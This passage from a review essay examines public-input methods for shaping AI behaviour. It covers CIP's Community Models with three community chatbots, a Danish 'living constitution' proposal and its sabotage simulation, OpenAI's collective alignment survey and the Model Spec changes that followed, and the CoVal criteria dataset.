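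Models also differ in how they apply the same principle. When two models both rated one of the original ICAI principles as relevant to a pair of answers, they chose the same answer 72% of the time. A single model, asked again, repeated its choice on about 81% of such pairs, so only part of the disagreement between models is noise.

The same difficulty applies to constitutions that people write themselves. Since Constitutional AI draws one principle at random for each comparison, the three principles above would produce a preference for A two times out of three. In CCAI, the random draw gave "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" the same chance of being used as any other principle on the public's list. Participants had voted on what the principles should say, but not on how much weight each should have.

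## Public input to working systems: Community Models and OpenAI's survey

The projects described so far produced lists of principles and, in a few cases, models trained for research. Two other projects aimed to shape systems that people would use. CIP helped small communities build chatbots for their own members. OpenAI surveyed the public and used the results to revise its Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

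### Constitutions for small communities

After CCAI, the Collective Intelligence Project wanted a version of the process that any group could run for itself. Its *Community Models* describes the result. As in CCAI, members propose principles and vote on each other's in Polis, and group-aware consensus decides which ones enter the constitution. But the participants are a self-defined community rather than a national sample, and they can use any open-source model.

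The bigger change is that the model applies the constitution while answering instead of being trained on it. It analyses the question against the constitution, drafts a response, evaluates the draft against the principles, and refines it before the user sees anything. Suppose a man on parole asks what to do about a missed curfew, and his community's constitution puts legal counsel before contact with parole officers. If the draft tells him to phone his officer, the evaluation should detect the conflict, and the refined answer would tell him to speak to a lawyer first.

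This resembles the criticism and rewriting in the first stage of Constitutional AI, except that it happens for every question instead of being used to produce training examples. A community can therefore edit its constitution and see the effect immediately, though each answer takes more computation. The executor problem remains because the model works from the whole list and has to settle conflicts between principles itself.

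The scoring also works less well for small communities. Group-aware consensus in effect adds one "agree" and one "disagree" vote to each group, which hardly matters with hundreds of voters. But if ten people form groups of seven and three, a statement they all agree with scores only 8/9 × 4/5 ≈ 0.71. CCAI's cut-off was 0.723, so a community split that way would need a lower cut-off to adopt any statement.

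One of the three communities CIP describes is a group of Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy. They wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain what AI policy would mean for different parts of their society. Their constitution emphasised knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and local examples for technical ideas. Much of this concerns the model's abilities more than its behaviour. A written principle can tell a model to answer in Sinhala but can't make it fluent, and CCAI's moderators might well have removed a statement asking for fluency because it describes a product feature.

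Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with ethical questions about privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. They asked for a model that would warn them about possible ethical red lines, respect the country's cultural and religious diversity, and suggest local solutions before outside intervention.

The Second Life Project is a community of people re-entering society after long prison sentences. They needed somewhere to ask questions they couldn't ask elsewhere, because therapists who work for parole departments can pass conversations on to parole agents. Their constitution called for awareness of trauma and of how parole officers operate, and it always put legal counsel before contact with an officer. CIP argues that outside experts would have been unlikely to identify that need. A defence lawyer might have, but a national vote like CCAI's almost certainly wouldn't have revealed it,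 since few voters would have been on parole.

### Why members made little use of the chatbots

All three communities finished their constitutions and got a working chatbot, but members often didn't use it much. CIP thinks this is mainly because a personal chatbot is the wrong place for collective rules. Anyone who wants a different kind of answer from ChatGPT can ask for it, and the leading models are increasingly good at adapting to individual users. Most people also use AI alone, so a community's endorsement matters little to them if its chatbot is less useful than the one they already have.

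The constitutions may have been part of the problem. CIP found that people readily agree on "be fair" or "be respectful" but struggle to say what that looks like in an answer or where current models fall short. It now suggests starting with specific questions that existing models get wrong and showing side by side how the community's model does better. STELA's focus groups had similarly started from flawed answers. CIP also concluded that a project like this needs a distribution plan from the start.

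Its other advice is to save collective constitutions for systems that an institution runs for many people, such as AI tutors in a school district, triage in a hospital or legal tools in a state court. A patient can't get around a hospital's triage rules by rewording a prompt. The advice is plausible, but the three chatbots don't test it. Members may have stayed away because the prototypes were slower or less capable than ChatGPT, and only a trial in an institution could show whether a constitution is more useful there.

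The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also gathers opinion on a much larger scale. *Democracy and AI*, its review of its work in 2025, reports six rounds of structured discussions that year, called Global Dialogues, with more than 10,000 participants across over 70 countries. Of these participants, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Weval, a companion project, turns people's concerns into tests of AI models. For example, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives took part in a process that produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias. Global Dialogues records what people think about AI and Weval measures how existing models behave, but neither project writes a constitution, so developers are left to decide what to change.

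### Recording disagreement in the constitution

Community Models, like CCAI, leaves out any principle that one opinion group strongly opposes. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such disputes into the constitution. Citizens and developers would keep revising this constitution, which would be for a national AI model. The paper uses Denmark as its example.

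They would mark each provision as settled, underdetermined or contested. A settled provision faces no material objection after deliberation. An underdetermined provision leaves a question open on purpose, for instance because the model operates in countries with conflicting laws. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who proposed each and why. All versions have equal standing, and the same committee drafts them so that the losing side doesn't end up with worse wording.

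To prevent people from using the "contested" label to avoid hard decisions, anyone who requests it has to show that the disagreement persists after informed deliberation, belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Polis votes alone couldn't show all of this, because the disagreement also has to correlate with people's social position.

When two versions of a rule conflict, Beltoft and colleagues leave the model's response to be settled in training and deployment. The model could present the range of views, follow the main version unless a particular deployment calls for the other, or refer the question to a human. These options would produce very different answers, so whoever trains or deploys the model would still make much of the decision.

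The researchers tested their process only in simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee seats went to developers and half to citizens chosen at random. Some citizens were saboteurs who mostly proposed harmful provisions. Honest committee members judged correctly whether a provision was harmful 85% of the time, and a provision needed votes from at least half the committee. A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the constitution were harmless. At least 95% of runs passed with saboteurs making up as much as 55% of citizens. When the saboteurs instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, they could make up as much as 80% of citizens before the pass rate fell below 95%.

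These figures depend heavily on the developers, all of whom the researchers assumed to be honest. Even if half of all citizens are saboteurs, about three quarters of such a committee is honest. The researchers also varied the number of developers while at least 75% of citizens were saboteurs using a mixture of the two tactics:

| Committee seats held by developers | Median share of provisions that were harmless |
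|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that filling the committee with trusted members reduces citizens' power. The simulation also labels every provision as harmful or harmless from the start, so it tests resistance to sabotage but not the situation the "contested" label is for, in which people disagree in good faith about what counts as harmful.

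### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI already had a list of rules, so it looked for places where the public disagreed with them. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes its survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Like STELA's participants, they judged sample answers rather than voting on rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to represent different views of how a model should respond.

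A model that OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. It is an executor in Clifford and colleagues' sense. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

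The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Language models often match people's choices without written principles, as they did in the ICAI experiments. Having GPT-5 Thinking rank the answers without the Spec would therefore show how much of the agreement comes from the document.

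### From rankings to changes in the Model Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations and suggested new wording. The ranker then ranked the answers again under that wording, and OpenAI selected the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. This search is much like ICAI's, except that it starts from an existing document. One variant examined large batches of conversations and another examined one at a time, but their proposals overlapped substantially.

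In the human-led method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then classified each change as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the participants' written explanations. The researcher sometimes noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't do this for a much larger number of participants.

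The research team then took the proposals through internal review, where OpenAI weighed them against its safety policy, changes already under way and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to those near the top.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new text keeps that condition and explicitly allows content for a broad audience about any topic, politician, party or campaign. OpenAI (2025) included this wording in the October version of the Model Spec. The change looks like what OpenAI calls a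 clarification, a case where participants wanted something the existing principles already supported but the text left unclear.

OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have changed the models' behavior more. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that participants supported more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individualised targeting, and postponed erotica pending more research and product work. The October Spec still restricted both, under rules that users can't override. OpenAI also says there that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec in May 2024, so the survey confirmed a demand for erotica that OpenAI already knew about.

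An example in the October Spec shows why rankings might be a poor guide to political persuasion. A 41-year-old father of two says he is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Someone ranking answers to this prompt would see a man asking for help with his own decision, and might well prefer the tailored answer.

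OpenAI accepts that its survey recorded preferences about individual prompts, and that participants didn't necessarily consider effects on society. This is a fair reason for caution, but it also results from how OpenAI designed the survey. The company could have briefed participants on the risks before surveying them again, as Meta did in its forum.

Participants also did not see the final proposals. OpenAI admits that it may have misinterpreted them, and that finding out would require asking them about each change and its effects on the models. That would come close to the ratification Bell and colleagues call for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. But decisions are still made inside OpenAI, where any employee can propose a change and representatives of various teams approve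 the final text.

### CoVal: criteria for individual prompts

Besides giving rankings, survey participants rated and wrote criteria for a good answer to each prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. The criteria are much more specific than most constitutional principles. When the prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the answer should include evidence from real pilot schemes, and another is that it should not hint that poorer people are lazy.

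For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own, which nobody else rated. An answer's score is the sum of the contributions from every criterion it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable total. Each contribution is

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

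Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. This removes some of the disagreements. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion in favor of relevant Islamic context and another against religious commentary unless the user requests it, but the core list includes neither.

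To test the scores, 982 people, including 685 from the original survey, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The figure isn't higher partly because people disagree with each other, so a single score can't match everyone. The scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the participants' averaged rankings did.

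The 75% figure may somewhat overstate the scores' accuracy. For each prompt, participants compared the favourite answer from the original survey with two rewrites, one of which the researchers had revised to satisfy more of the criteria. If people liked that rewrite because it was more thorough, the scores would look accurate even if the criteria didn't capture why people preferred it. On the original answers, the scores matched the group's ranking for only about 60% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two results are hard to compare because the original answers varied more in their scores.

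Even criteria this specific leave room for interpretation. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core list, the model should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It is hard to see how an answer could do both, but the chat version of GPT-5 received full marks on each. Its answer urged kindness and left a blank for the family's beliefs, but did not say that the two kinds of relationship are morally equal.
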